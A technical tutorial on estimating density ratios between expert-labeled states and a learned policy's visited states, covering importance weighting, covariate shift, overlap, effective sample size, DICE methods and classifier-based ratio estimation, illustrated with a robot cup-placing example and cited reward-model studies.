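# Estimating density ratios between expert-labeled states and states a learned policy visits

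## Why a reward model trained on labeled states can misjudge the states a policy visits

Density ratio estimation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how much more common something is in one dataset than in another. It can help in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and error. An expert often grades some of the situations that come up in a task, but the program later encounters different ones. Knowing how the two sets differ makes it possible to correct for part of the difference.

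A state describes the situation at one moment, for instance a camera image together with the angles of a robot's joints. A policy, written π, is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. To improve a policy, engineers need a reward, a number that records how good a state is. For many tasks, no instrument measures the reward, so a person has to judge it by looking. Because nobody can look at every state, engineers collect an expert's labels for some states and fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts the reward or success label an expert would give a state. They then use the reward model to score the states the expert never saw.

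Labels can be scarce simply because they are recorded less often than states. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes work on deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. The device recorded a patient's neural signals every second, but a score for slowness of movement arrived only every 120 seconds, so roughly one state in 120 had a label.

The accuracy of a reward model's scores depends on two distributions. The labeled distribution, p_L(s), is the one the expert-labeled states came from. The visitation distribution, d_π(s), is how often policy π visits each state s, across time steps and episodes (an episode is one attempt at the task). Engineers usually test a reward model on labels held back from training, which also come from p_L, but the scores need to be accurate on the states the policy visits, which follow d_π.

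### The cup and the shelf

In a hypothetical example with made-up figures, a robot arm has to place a cup on a shelf, and an expert has labeled 1,000 states as success or failure. The states fall into three regions: in A the cup is in the gripper, in B it is near the shelf, and in C it is on the shelf's edge. Most of the labels come from region A, but the policy now spends most of its time in region C.

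| Region | Share of labels, p_L | Share of the policy's visits, d_π | d_π / p_L | Reward model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the gripper | 70% | 10% | 0.143 | 5% |
| B, near the shelf | 25% | 30% | 1.2 | 10% |
| C, on the shelf's edge | 5% | 60% | 12 | 40% |

The error is the share of states on which the reward model's prediction differs from the expert's label. On labeled states it averages 0.70 × 5% + 0.25 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 8%. On the states the policy visits, the same reward model's error averages 0.10 × 5% + 0.30 × 10% + 0.60 × 40% = 27.5%. A new batch of labels from the original source would again give about 8%, so an engineer who checked only that number would miss the higher error.

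Some of the drift toward region C is harmless, because a policy gets farther into the task as it improves. But the drift can also be harmful, because training pushes the policy toward high scores. If the reward model overrates some kind of failure, training can make that failure more common.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) measured this effect on a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward model, Robometer, scored each attempt from camera images. It looked accurate on the initial policy's attempts, with an AUROC of 0.850. AUROC is the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, so guessing would give 0.5. But when successes were compared only with attempts that opened the wrong drawer, the AUROC was 0.539. Those attempts were only about one failure in six, so they barely affected the overall figure. Training the policy against Robometer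 then raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points and its rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training the same policy on the simulator's record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and hardly changed the rate of wrong-drawer failures. This indicates that the reward model caused the increase in those failures, not the task or the training method.

Other reward models have the same weakness. *Robometer* (2026), the paper that introduced Luo and colleagues' reward model, reports that an alternative called RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot handled the wrong object. A policy trained on those scores often dropped toy corn into the dish rack instead of the pot.

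### The importance-weighting identity

The density ratio, or weight, of a state is w(s) = d_π(s) / p_L(s). It is above 1 for states that the policy visits more often than the labeled distribution contains them, and below 1 for the rest. Write ℓ(s) for the reward model's expected loss on state s, where the loss is any measure of disagreement between its prediction and the expert's label. Then one line connects the two averages:

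E_dπ[ℓ] = Σ d_π(s) ℓ(s) = Σ p_L(s) · [d_π(s) / p_L(s)] · ℓ(s) = E_pL[w · ℓ]

The sums run over all states, and integrals replace them when states are continuous. The middle step multiplies and divides by p_L(s). The left side is the average we want, taken over the states the policy visits. The right side is an average over labeled states, which an engineer can compute. In the cup example, the right side is 0.70 × 0.143 × 5% + 0.25 × 1.2 × 10% + 0.05 × 12 × 40%, which again comes to 27.5% and requires no new labels.

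Statisticians have long used importance weighting. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) connects it to importance sampling, a technique from around 1950 for computing averages under a distribution that is hard to sample from.

The identity holds for any fixed reward model, so it can guide training as well as testing. Instead of minimizing the average loss on the labeled states, the engineer multiplies each state's loss by its weight and minimizes the weighted average. This changes which tradeoffs between regions reduce the training loss. Suppose a small reward model could halve its error in region C, from 40% to 20%, but only by doubling its error in region A, from 5% to 10%. This would raise the average error on labeled states from 8% to 10.5%, so ordinary training would avoid it. But it would lower the average error on the policy's states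 from 27.5% to 16%, so weighted training would favor it. A flexible model may not face this tradeoff, since it can fit all the regions at once, and it is much less clear whether weighting helps such a model.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, give the formal guarantee that, for a fixed model and correct weights, the weighted average loss on the training sample is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the target distribution. The guarantee requires covariate shift and overlap, and the one-line derivation assumed both implicitly.

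### Covariate shift: the same state must receive the same label

Covariate shift means that the inputs, or covariates (here the states), have different distributions, but the same state would receive the same label. Kimura and Hino trace this assumption to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. It allows the derivation to use the same ℓ(s) on both sides. If experts would label the policy's states by a different standard, ℓ(s) differs between the labeled set and the policy, and no weight that depends only on the state can correct the difference.

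Suppose the reward model errs on 40% of the labeled states in region C but on 60% of the policy's states there. The weighted estimate stays at 27.5%, while the true error is 0.5% + 3% + 36% = 39.5%. Weighted training has the same problem, because it gives a weight of 12 to the labels that no longer apply.

The same recorded state can get one label in the labeled set and another among the states the policy visits. This can happen when the expert who labels later is stricter about a cup that overhangs the edge by a centimeter, or when the recorded state leaves out something the label depends on. From a low camera, for example, a cup resting on the shelf may look nearly the same as one the gripper holds just above it. If most such images in the labeled set show a resting cup and most of those from the policy show a held one, the same image should usually be labeled a success in the first set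 and a failure in the second.

Lu and colleagues list several kinds of shift that break the condition. One is class-prior shift, in which the proportion of each label changes but the examples within each label look the same. A policy that succeeds more often could cause such a shift, making an ambiguous image more likely to show a success even though the experts' standards haven't changed. In the general case, where the states and the labels may both shift in unknown ways, Lu and colleagues consider some labeled data from the target distribution essential. For a reward model, that would mean expert labels on a few of the policy's own states.

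### Overlap: the labels must reach where the policy goes

Overlap is the extent to which states the policy visits also occur in the labeled distribution. The identity requires p_L(s) > 0 wherever d_π(s) > 0. If the policy visits a state where p_L(s) = 0, the ratio divides by zero and the sum over labeled states omits that state.

The omission is easy to miss because the calculation still returns a number. Suppose 75% of the expert's labels come from region A, 25% from region B, and none from region C, which accounts for 60% of the policy's visits. The weights for A and B are then 0.133 and 1.2, and the weighted error is 3.5%. The true error is 27.5%, so weighting has made the estimate worse than the unweighted 6.25%. The omission can be detected from the average weight over the labeled distribution, which should be 1 when overlap holds but is 0.4 here because the sum leaves out region C.

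Poor overlap causes problems well before it reaches zero. Zhu and colleagues require a finite upper limit on the ratio between a policy's visits and the data. The size of that limit matters because the average loss on the policy's states can be at most the largest ratio times the average loss on the labeled states. With a largest ratio of 12 and a labeled error of 8%, the bound guarantees only that the error for the cup is no more than 96%.

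*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) contains a real case of missing overlap. The study used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to judge whether a simulated robot arm had placed a cube in a tray. With the tray and a low front camera, the model accepted none of the failures in a diagnostic set of prepared outcomes. In later runs where a policy was learning, it did accept failures, and 81% of them were hovers, in which the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor.

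The diagnostic set missed the judge's errors because every hover in it was above the tray's rim, where the gap under the cube is easy to see. The learning policies also produced hovers below the rim, which hides the gap from the camera. In a separate test on 40 scenes, the judge accepted 0 of 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of 160 below it. Reweighting the diagnostic set could not have revealed this problem, because the judge made no false acceptances on that set and its false-acceptance rate would have stayed at zero under any weights.

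Guan and colleagues then ran an experiment in which the judge had no influence on training. The policy learned only from attempts that the simulator had confirmed as successes, and it succeeded 97.0% of the time, against 66.8% for an untrained policy. The same unchanged judge accepted 50.0% of the trained policy's hovers and 31.1% of the untrained policy's. Of the trained policy's hovers, 52.6% were below the rim, against 31.3% for the untrained policy. Accepted hovers still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts because the trained policy rarely hovered. Selection for success was not the only cause of the higher acceptance rate, since refitting the policy to all of its own attempts, good and bad, also raised the rate by about 10 points.

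The definition of the state partly determines which of the two conditions fails here. If the state includes the cube's height, overlap fails because the diagnostic set contains no low hovers. If the state is only the camera image, a low hover may look so much like a finished placement that overlap seems to hold, and the covariate shift assumption fails instead.

### What weighted labels are worth

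Even when both conditions hold, weighting has a price. In the cup example 50 of the 1,000 labels are in region C, and after weighting they carry 600 of the total weight of 1,000. If those 50 states happen to be unusual, the other 950 do little to make up for it. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The sums run over the labeled states. ESS is roughly the number of equally weighted labels that the weighted labels are worth. It equals the number of labels when all the weights are the same, and it equals 1 when a single label has all the weight. For the cup:

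- Σw = 700 × 0.143 + 250 × 1.2 + 50 × 12 = 1,000
- Σw² = 700 × 0.0204 + 250 × 1.44 + 50 × 144 ≈ 7,574
- ESS = 1,000² / 7,574 ≈ 132

The 1,000 labels therefore have an effective sample size (ESS) of about 132. Region C contributes 7,200 of the 7,574 in the denominator, and the result is very sensitive to how many labels lie there. With 5 labels in region C instead of 50, and the other 45 moved to region A, the weight in C would be 120 and the ESS about 14. Practitioners often cap the largest weights, which is called clipping. This recovers some of the lost sample size but biases the estimate.

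Effective sample size (ESS) is a fairly rough rule of thumb. It is based on the ratio of the variance of an average over plain samples to the variance of the weighted average. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira et al., 2018) traces the familiar formula to a 1992 derivation by Kong and criticizes the number of assumptions and approximations in that derivation. One weakness is that the formula contains the weights but not the values they multiply.

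In the cup example, the weighted estimate of the reward model's error has a standard error of about 5.3 percentage points, even with exact weights. A plain average over 1,000 labels from the policy's own states would have a standard error of about 1.4 points. Going by the ratio of the variances, the weighted labels are worth about 70 labels from the policy's own states for estimating this error. That is little more than half of what the ESS suggests, because the reward model errs most on the states with the largest weights.

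### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) formalized the problem of learning to act when the reward is available only in some situations. Paul Christiano, and Dario Amodei with several coauthors, had already discussed the idea as a research direction. The paper defines the problem using Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP is a mathematical description of a task that specifies its states, the available actions, how actions change the state, and the reward. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning uses a small set of labeled MDPs and a larger set of unlabeled ones, both sampled from the same distribution. The agent can gather experience in all of them but can evaluate the reward only in the labeled ones, and its goal is to do well across the whole distribution. For a self-driving car, the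 labeled MDPs might be closed test courses and the unlabeled ones real highways and city streets.

Reward regression fits a reward model to the labeled settings by supervised learning, then trains the policy on the model's scores in the unlabeled settings. Finn and colleagues thought a reward function may carry over to new settings more easily than a policy does, because it is separate from the rest of the task. But they expected reward regression to suffer from domain shift. The states in the unlabeled settings may have a different distribution, so a model fitted to the labeled states may misjudge them.

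The S3G method uses the unlabeled experience when fitting the reward. It first trains a policy in the labeled settings and records the policy's attempts. Then, in the unlabeled settings, it alternates between fitting a reward function that makes the recorded attempts likely compared with other attempts and improving the policy on that reward. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior, but it uses the agent's own earlier attempts instead of human demonstrations.

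The experiments used simulated robots whose unlabeled settings were harder than the labeled ones. A point robot had to get around an obstacle of height 0.5, while its labels came from an obstacle of height 0.2. A two-joint arm with up to 100 times the largest mass in its labeled settings had to reach a target. A running robot, the half-cheetah, had to jump a 0.5 meter wall, while its labels came from a 0.2 meter wall. Finn and colleagues tested each policy across a range of labeled and unlabeled settings. They also trained an "oracle" policy with access to the true reward everywhere.

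| Task | Policy from labeled settings only | Reward regression | S3G | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Two-joint arm | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Half-cheetah | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

S3G had a higher success rate than reward regression in all three tasks. On the obstacle and arm tasks, the regressed reward did worse than no further training at all. This is consistent with domain shift, but on the obstacle task even the oracle, which trains on the true reward, reached only 36% success, so errors in the reward model cannot explain most of regression's poor result there. Finn and colleagues attribute the oracle's result to shaping. A true reward can be hard to learn from with limited data, and S3G's learned reward happened to be easier to learn from. The half-cheetah is perhaps the cleaner comparison, and there regression helped a good deal, though it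 stayed 13 points below the oracle.

The regression in these experiments did not use density-ratio weights, so the results don't show how much weighting would have helped. For the half-cheetah, the labeled states may well have overlapped poorly with the states the policy visited, since a robot that has practiced on a 0.2 meter wall probably supplies few labeled states at the height needed to clear a 0.5 meter wall.

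Recent work uses very few labels. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study which states an expert should label in a fixed set of recorded experience without rewards. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove a limit on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. One part of the limit depends only on the recorded experience. The other grows with the reward model's uncertainty, averaged over the states the best policy would visit, so uncertainty about other states does not affect the limit.

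Nobody knows in advance which states the best policy will visit, so SURE approximates them by favoring states from which the current policy tends to reach the states with the highest estimated value. Among those, it favors states where the reward model is uncertain. After each new label, it refits the reward model and the policy and chooses again. SURE thus shapes the labeled distribution while an expert is still available, whereas weighting corrects for that distribution afterward. Across two maze tasks, a two-room navigation task and the half-cheetah, SURE required labels on between 0.15% and 3.17% of states to reach 95% of the return from full labeling. For the half-cheetah, it required labels on 0.71% of states, compared with 7.06% when states were labeled at random.

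## Choosing the two distributions and collecting samples from them

Because a policy changes as it trains, an engineer has to decide which of its visits to count, which the cup example took as given. This decision affects both the size and the meaning of the weights, so it comes before choosing an estimator.

### Which policy's visits to use

The target is usually the current policy, because the reward model will score that policy's attempts next. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) chose this target for language models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Refitting the reward model after every policy update would have been ideal but would have taken too much computation, so they refitted it after every 100,000 training samples and reset the target to the current policy each time.

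A policy that has just changed has produced few states, so engineers can pool states from several recent policies. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2020) did this with a small store of recent attempts in *Experience Replay with Likelihood-free Importance Weights*. Pooling also makes the weights less extreme. Suppose half of the pooled states come from the current cup policy and half from an earlier policy that visited the three regions in the same proportions as the labeled set. Region C then makes up 32.5% of the target instead of 60%, its weight falls from 12 to 6.5, and the ESS rises from 132 to 378. But the reward model is then fitted to a policy that spends about half as much time at the shelf's edge as the current one does.

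The states that matter most may be those the policy will visit after its next update, because the reward model's scores determine that update. These states cannot be sampled yet, but states the current policy visits are a fair substitute if the updates are small. Ackermann and colleagues keep them small by penalizing the policy for moving away from the one they last used as the target.

### Discounted and undiscounted visits

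Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. Visits can be discounted in the same way:

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s)

Undiscounted visits give every time step the same weight, while discounting can put most of the weight on early steps. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) note in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* that simulated robot tasks commonly use γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps. With those values, the first 100 steps account for 63% of the discounted visits and the last 500 for less than 1%. A reward model trained with this weighting would learn little about a cup that reaches the shelf late in the episode.

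The choice between discounted and undiscounted visits depends on how the training algorithm uses the scores. Undiscounted visits are better suited to code that leaves γ^t out of the policy update, because a late state then influences the policy as much as an early one. Tang and colleagues point out that most practical code leaves it out.

### What to weight

The weight should cover everything the expert's label depends on. Covering more than that adds variance without correcting anything. In the table, μ is the policy that produced the labeled data.

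| What the expert labels | Weight | Do action probabilities suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| A state | d_π(s) / p_L(s) | No |
| A state and an action | State ratio × π(a\|s) / μ(a\|s) | No |
| A whole trajectory | Product of the action ratios | Yes, if starting states match |
| Two responses to one prompt, compared | Product of the two response ratios | Yes, if prompts match |

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in an attempt. Its probability under a policy is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel from the ratio and only the ratios of action probabilities remain.

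A policy can reach a single state by many routes, so the probability of the state is a sum over those routes. The density ratio for a state is therefore a ratio of two sums, and the environment's transition probabilities generally don't cancel from it.

### A worked example with two routes

Suppose we record one state from each attempt with the cup, the robot's state after two actions. The first action brings the cup toward the shelf from above or from the side, though the old policy sometimes waits instead. The second action may move the cup to the shelf's edge, region C. The old policy makes that move with probability 0.1 and the new policy with probability 0.6.

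| Route to region C | Old policy | New policy | Trajectory weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| From above | 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% | 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% | 3 |
| From the side | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% | 48 |
| Both routes together | 5% | 60% | 12 on average |

The state ratio is the average trajectory weight among the old policy's arrivals in region C. Four in five of those arrivals came from above, so the average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 48 = 12. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove the general version of this result for state-action pairs at a given time step. The ratio for the last action alone is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 on either route, half the correct state ratio, because it doesn't account for how the robot got into position.

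Both kinds of weight give region C the same total, but trajectory weights spread it less evenly. Of the 50 labels there, 40 would have a weight of 3 and 10 a weight of 48. The ESS of all 1,000 labels would fall from 132 to at most 42. This loss has no benefit if the expert's label depends only on where the cup is.

Trajectory weights also need more overlap. Suppose all the old policy's arrivals in region C had been from above. The state ratio would still be 12, but the trajectory weight would be only 2.4 because no labeled trajectory could represent the new policy's side approaches. Region C would then receive 12% of the total weight instead of 60%.

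### How trajectory weights grow with length

In a longer task, the gap between the two kinds of weight can become very large. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with states arranged in a circle. One policy usually steps clockwise, and the other steps counterclockwise with the same probability. In the long run, both visit every state equally often, so every state ratio is 1.

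Suppose the old policy steps clockwise 60% of the time and the new one 40%. Each clockwise step multiplies the trajectory weight by 2/3, and each counterclockwise step multiplies it by 3/2. The average squared ratio for one step is 0.6 × 4/9 + 0.4 × 9/4 ≈ 1.17. The steps are independent, so the average squared weight is this number raised to the number of steps. It is about 4.7 after 10 steps and about 5 million after 100. The average weight is always 1, so 5 million trajectories of 100 steps would be roughly as informative as one equally weighted trajectory.

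State ratios don't always reduce the variance, however. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill built a two-step task in which the variance was 0.23 with trajectory weights and 0.32 with exact state-action ratios. The estimate summed the rewards from both steps, and the weighted rewards were correlated differently under the two schemes. If each episode contributes one labeled state, and the loss depends only on that state, exact state ratios cannot increase the variance. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill also give conditions under which the variance grows exponentially with episode length for trajectory weights but only polynomially for state ratios.

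### When the ratio is exactly computable

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, treat the prompt and the tokens so far as the state. Adding a token leads to exactly one new state, and each state can be reached in only one way, so the state ratio equals the trajectory weight, which is exactly the product of the token ratios. If a reward model scores whole responses and the prompts stay the same, no density-ratio estimator is needed.

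Even when the weight is exact, its variance grows with the length of the response, because there are no alternative routes to average over. Zhang and colleagues show that, if the token ratios are independent, the variance of their product is Π(1 + χ²_t) − 1, where χ²_t measures how much the two models' probabilities differ at token t. If χ²_t is 0.01 at every token, the variance for a 500-token response is about 144, and a thousand labeled responses would have an ESS of about 7. Some training algorithms use only the latest token's ratio, which varies much less but leaves out the shift in the preceding text, like using 6 instead of 12 in the cup example.

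The calculation also requires the probabilities with which the labeled responses were actually sampled. Ackermann and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since it rules out preference data from policies whose probabilities are unknown. Saved probabilities can also be wrong. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that generation and training software can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical model weights.

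Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, identify other sources of error:

- Top-p sampling draws only from the most likely tokens, so the model's full probabilities are not the ones that produced the text. It also gives some responses zero probability, which can break overlap.
- Converting a response to text and back can split it into different tokens.
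- Keeping only responses with certain rewards changes the distribution in a way the token probabilities don't reflect.

Engineers nearly always have to estimate the ratio for a robot, because nobody knows the exact probability that the gripper, the cup and the camera will together produce a given image. If a person picked the labeled images from a larger collection, even a perfect model of the robot would not be enough to compute p_L. But engineers can usually run the policy and record its states, which requires no labels. With samples from both distributions, they can estimate the ratio using a classifier, kernel mean matching or KLIEP.

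### Estimating the ratio without running the policy

Running a new policy can be dangerous or expensive, for example when it chooses medical treatments. The DICE methods (short for distribution correction estimation) need only logged transitions, which are records of a state, the action taken and the next state. They use the fact that a policy's visits must balance:

d_π(s′) = (1 − γ) β(s′) + γ Σ d_π(s) π(a|s) T(s′|s, a)

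Here β is the distribution of starting states and T is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The equation means that every visit to a state is either a start there or an arrival from another state. DICE methods write the unknown d_π as a ratio times the log's distribution, then look for the ratio that makes the visits balance. The log supplies transitions sampled from T, and the engineer can sample the new policy's action in a logged state without carrying it out. DualDICE (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) trains two functions against each other. One represents the ratio and the other searches for places where the visits fail to balance. The method works without information about which policies produced the log, but the log must cover every state the new policy would visit and every action it would take there.

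DualDICE requires γ below 1, while *GenDICE* (2020) also handles undiscounted visits. Both can be hard to train. *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian* (Yang, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) shows that the DICE methods solve versions of the same optimization problem, and that standard gradient training on its basic form isn't guaranteed to converge. Neural networks can make this worse. When *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) used DualDICE as a baseline, some of the estimated ratios were negative, which is impossible for a true ratio.

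DICE estimates the density ratio between the policy and the log, but the weights for a reward model require the ratio between the policy and the labeled states. The two ratios agree if the expert labeled a random sample of the log. Otherwise, the engineer also needs the ratio between the log and the labeled set. DICE methods usually return state-action ratios, so for a reward model that scores only states, the engineer has to average these ratios over the logged actions in each state.

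### Sampling mistakes that distort the weights

Consecutive states in an episode are often nearly identical. If an engineer splits states at random into training and test sets, almost the same image can land in both, and an estimator that has memorized particular episodes will look accurate. Assigning whole episodes to one set or the other avoids this. Correlation between states also makes a sample less informative than its number of states suggests, so the number of episodes matters too. By a standard formula from survey statistics, 1,000 states from 20 episodes, with a correlation of 0.5 between states in the same episode, estimate an average only about as precisely as 39 independent states would.

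Samples also go out of date as the policy changes. In one experiment, Li and colleagues kept training a language model on responses from its initial version. By step 11, the ESS of the weights between the initial and current versions had fallen below half the number of samples, and importance weighting no longer kept training close to what fresh samples would have given. They recommend switching to a newer version of the policy for sampling at that threshold. An engineer training a robot may not be able to compute the same ratio, but can record which version of the policy produced each state and collect new states before each refit of the reward model.

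Differences in recording can look like differences in behavior. Suppose the recording for the labeled set ends after a policy has spent 70 steps in region A, 25 in B and 5 in C. If a second recording of the same policy runs for another 100 steps in region C while the cup sits on the edge, region C's share rises from 5% to 52.5%. The estimated weight for region C would be 10.5 even though the policy hasn't changed.

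*Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé, 2026) describes a similar effect in image generators that remove noise in stages. The measured difference between two sets of states is at least as large as the difference in how often each noise level appears in them, even if the images at every level match perfectly. For a robot, time steps take the place of noise levels.

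Episode length can have the same effect. If half of all attempts succeed after 50 steps and the other half fail after 200, pooling every step takes 80% of the states from failed attempts, while drawing one state per attempt takes 50%. Either rule can be reasonable, depending on how training uses the scores, but an engineer should use the same one for both sets.

The last mistake is harder to detect because it affects the labels. Suppose 20% of the cups that look alike in images of the shelf's edge are unstable, and an expert standing beside the robot can see those cups wobble. If the expert prefers to label wobbling cups, perhaps half of the labeled images will be failures instead of 20%, which breaks the covariate shift assumption.

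The engineer can prevent this by choosing states at random or by a rule that uses only the recorded observation. SURE uses such a rule, picking states based on estimates computed from the recorded data. The engineer can also add the missing information to the state, such as a reading from a motion sensor, if it is available for the policy's states too. Compressing the state to make the ratio easier to estimate can bring the problem back by discarding information that the expert used.

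## Estimating the ratio with a classifier

A common way to estimate the density ratio is to train a classifier to tell labeled states apart from states recorded from the policy. The classifier's odds that a labeled state came from the policy determine how much weight its label should get. If the classifier gives a labeled state a probability near 1 of having come from the policy, then states like it are much more common among the policy's visits than in the labeled set, and its label should get a large weight.

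### From odds to weights

Pool n_L labeled states with n_π policy states, and write c(s) for the probability that a pooled state s came from the policy. By Bayes' rule,

c(s) = n_π d_π(s) / [n_π d_π(s) + n_L p_L(s)]

The probability that s came from the labeled set, 1 − c(s), has the same denominator but n_L p_L(s) as its numerator. Dividing c(s) by 1 − c(s) cancels the denominator and leaves (n_π / n_L) · d_π(s) / p_L(s). Solving for the density ratio gives

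w(s) = [c(s) / (1 − c(s))] · (n_L / n_π)

The term in brackets is the odds that the state came from the policy, and n_L / n_π corrects for the sizes of the two sets. In the cup example, suppose the engineer records 4,000 of the policy's states to compare with the 1,000 labeled ones.

| Region | Labeled states | Policy states | c | Odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the gripper | 700 | 400 | 0.364 | 0.571 | 0.143 |
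| B, near the shelf | 250 | 1,200 | 0.828 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| C, on the shelf's edge | 50 | 2,400 | 0.980 | 48 | 12 |

These are the weights we calculated earlier from the known shares. The classifier gives them without a model of either distribution. This is useful for camera images, because modeling their full distribution is much harder than telling two sets of images apart.

Without the correction for set sizes, every weight here would be four times too large. That wouldn't change which reward model minimizes the weighted loss, but it would make the training steps larger and change the effect of any fixed cap on the weights. Some engineers instead train the classifier on balanced batches, with equally many states from each set, as in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025). The odds then equal the ratio, and multiplying them by 1,000 / 4,000 would wrongly reduce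 region C's weight from 12 to 3.

### The procedure

1. Pool the states and mark each one with the set it came from. The expert's success and failure labels play no part in this step.
2. Divide the episodes into, say, five folds, keeping all the states from an episode in the same fold.
3. Train a classifier on four of the folds with the logistic loss, which is −log c(s) for a policy state and −log(1 − c(s)) for a labeled one. Repeat until each fold has been the one left out.
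4. Calibrate the outputs on the left-out states, so that about 98% of the states with c = 0.98 really did come from the policy.
5. Convert the calibrated odds to weights using the set sizes. If the folds differ in their mix of labeled and policy states, use the counts from the states that set the calibration.
6. Give each labeled state the weight from the classifier that did not train on its fold.

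Statisticians call this rotation cross-fitting. It matters because a flexible classifier can memorize its training states. A labeled state in region C should have c = 0.98, but if the classifier has memorized that the image came from the labeled set, c might fall to 0.5. The weight would then be 0.25 instead of 12. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) describes how overfitting makes the predictions too confident and the importance weights too small.

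With plenty of data, an engineer can use separate sets of states instead of rotating them. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) divided 70,000 simulated records into 20,000 for the classifier, 20,000 for the reward model, 10,000 for calibrating the reward model and 20,000 for evaluation. With only 1,000 expert labels, cross-fitting is usually better because every label can still help train the reward model.

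### How sensitive the weights are

With 1,000 labeled and 4,000 policy states, c = 0.96 gives a weight of 24 / 4 = 6 and c = 0.98 gives 49 / 4 = 12.25, so a difference of 0.02 in the classifier's output roughly doubles the weight. Near the middle of the range, increasing c from 0.50 to 0.52 only raises the weight from 0.25 to 0.27.

This difference changes the engineer's estimate of the reward model's error on the policy's states. The weighted estimate is 15.5% if region C's weight is 6 and 28% if it is 12.25. The true error is 27.5%.

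The slope of the weight with respect to c is (n_L / n_π) / (1 − c)². With equal set sizes this equals (1 + w)², so a small error in c changes a weight of 12 by about 169 times the error, but a weight of 1 by only about 4 times. Pandian and Baheri's bound on the error of a weighted loss similarly multiplies the classifier's average error by (1 + C)², where C is the cap on the weights. They used a cap of 2, which gives a factor of 9.

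Errors in the classifier can also be measured in the log odds, or logit. Adding 0.7 to the logit roughly doubles the weight at any state, so a given error in the logit always produces the same percentage error in the weight.

### Why good accuracy does not imply good ratios

Accuracy depends only on whether c is above or below 0.5. In the cup example, the ideal classifier attributes region A to the labeled set and regions B and C to the policy, which is correct for 4,300 of the 5,000 states, or 86%. A classifier with c = 0.4 in region A and 0.6 in regions B and C would be equally accurate, but it would give both B and C a weight of 0.375, when the correct weights are 1.2 and 12.

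AUROC has a similar weakness, since it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every logit changes neither AUROC nor accuracy, but it lowers region C's weight from 12 to 1.7. *A Guide to Constraining Effective Field Theories with Machine Learning* (2018) warns of this in particle physics, where a classifier may separate two kinds of events well even though its output isn't a probability.

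A classifier with low accuracy can still give the correct weights. If the labeled and policy states have the same distribution and the sets are equally large, no classifier can do better than 50%, and the correct weight is 1 everywhere. Very high accuracy is more worrying because ratio estimation works better when the distributions overlap, as *Generative Adversarial Nets from a Density Ratio Estimation Perspective* (2016) points out. On images, a classifier can often separate the sets almost perfectly, sometimes by a detail irrelevant to the task, such as the lighting, and c then approaches 0 or 1.

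### Calibrating the classifier

Temperature scaling, a simple calibration method, divides every logit by the same number. The engineer chooses the number that gives the lowest logistic loss on held-out states. Malmir and colleagues fitted this number to predictions from five left-out folds. Because temperature scaling uses a single number, it can correct general overconfidence but not an error confined to one region.

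A more flexible method groups held-out states by score and counts the policy states and labeled states in each group. Suppose the highest-scoring group in one fold contains 480 policy states and 10 labeled ones. The odds are then 48 and the weight is 12, regardless of the raw scores. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) shows that such calibration can recover the exact ratio if the score always increases with the ratio.

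The group's 10 labeled states also limit how well anyone can calibrate the largest weights. Even if the states are independent, the count could easily have been 7 or 13, which would give weights of 17 or 9. Combining all five folds raises the count to 50 and narrows the range to about 10.5 to 14. Correlation between states in the same episode would widen the range.

Ordinary summary measures can miss an error at this end of the scale. If c in region C is 0.96 instead of 0.98, the point on a calibration plot stays close to the diagonal, and the average logistic loss rises by less than 1%. But the weight is half what it should be, in a region that should account for 60% of the total weight. Plotting logits instead of probabilities makes the error easier to see, as does printing the number of labeled states behind each point.

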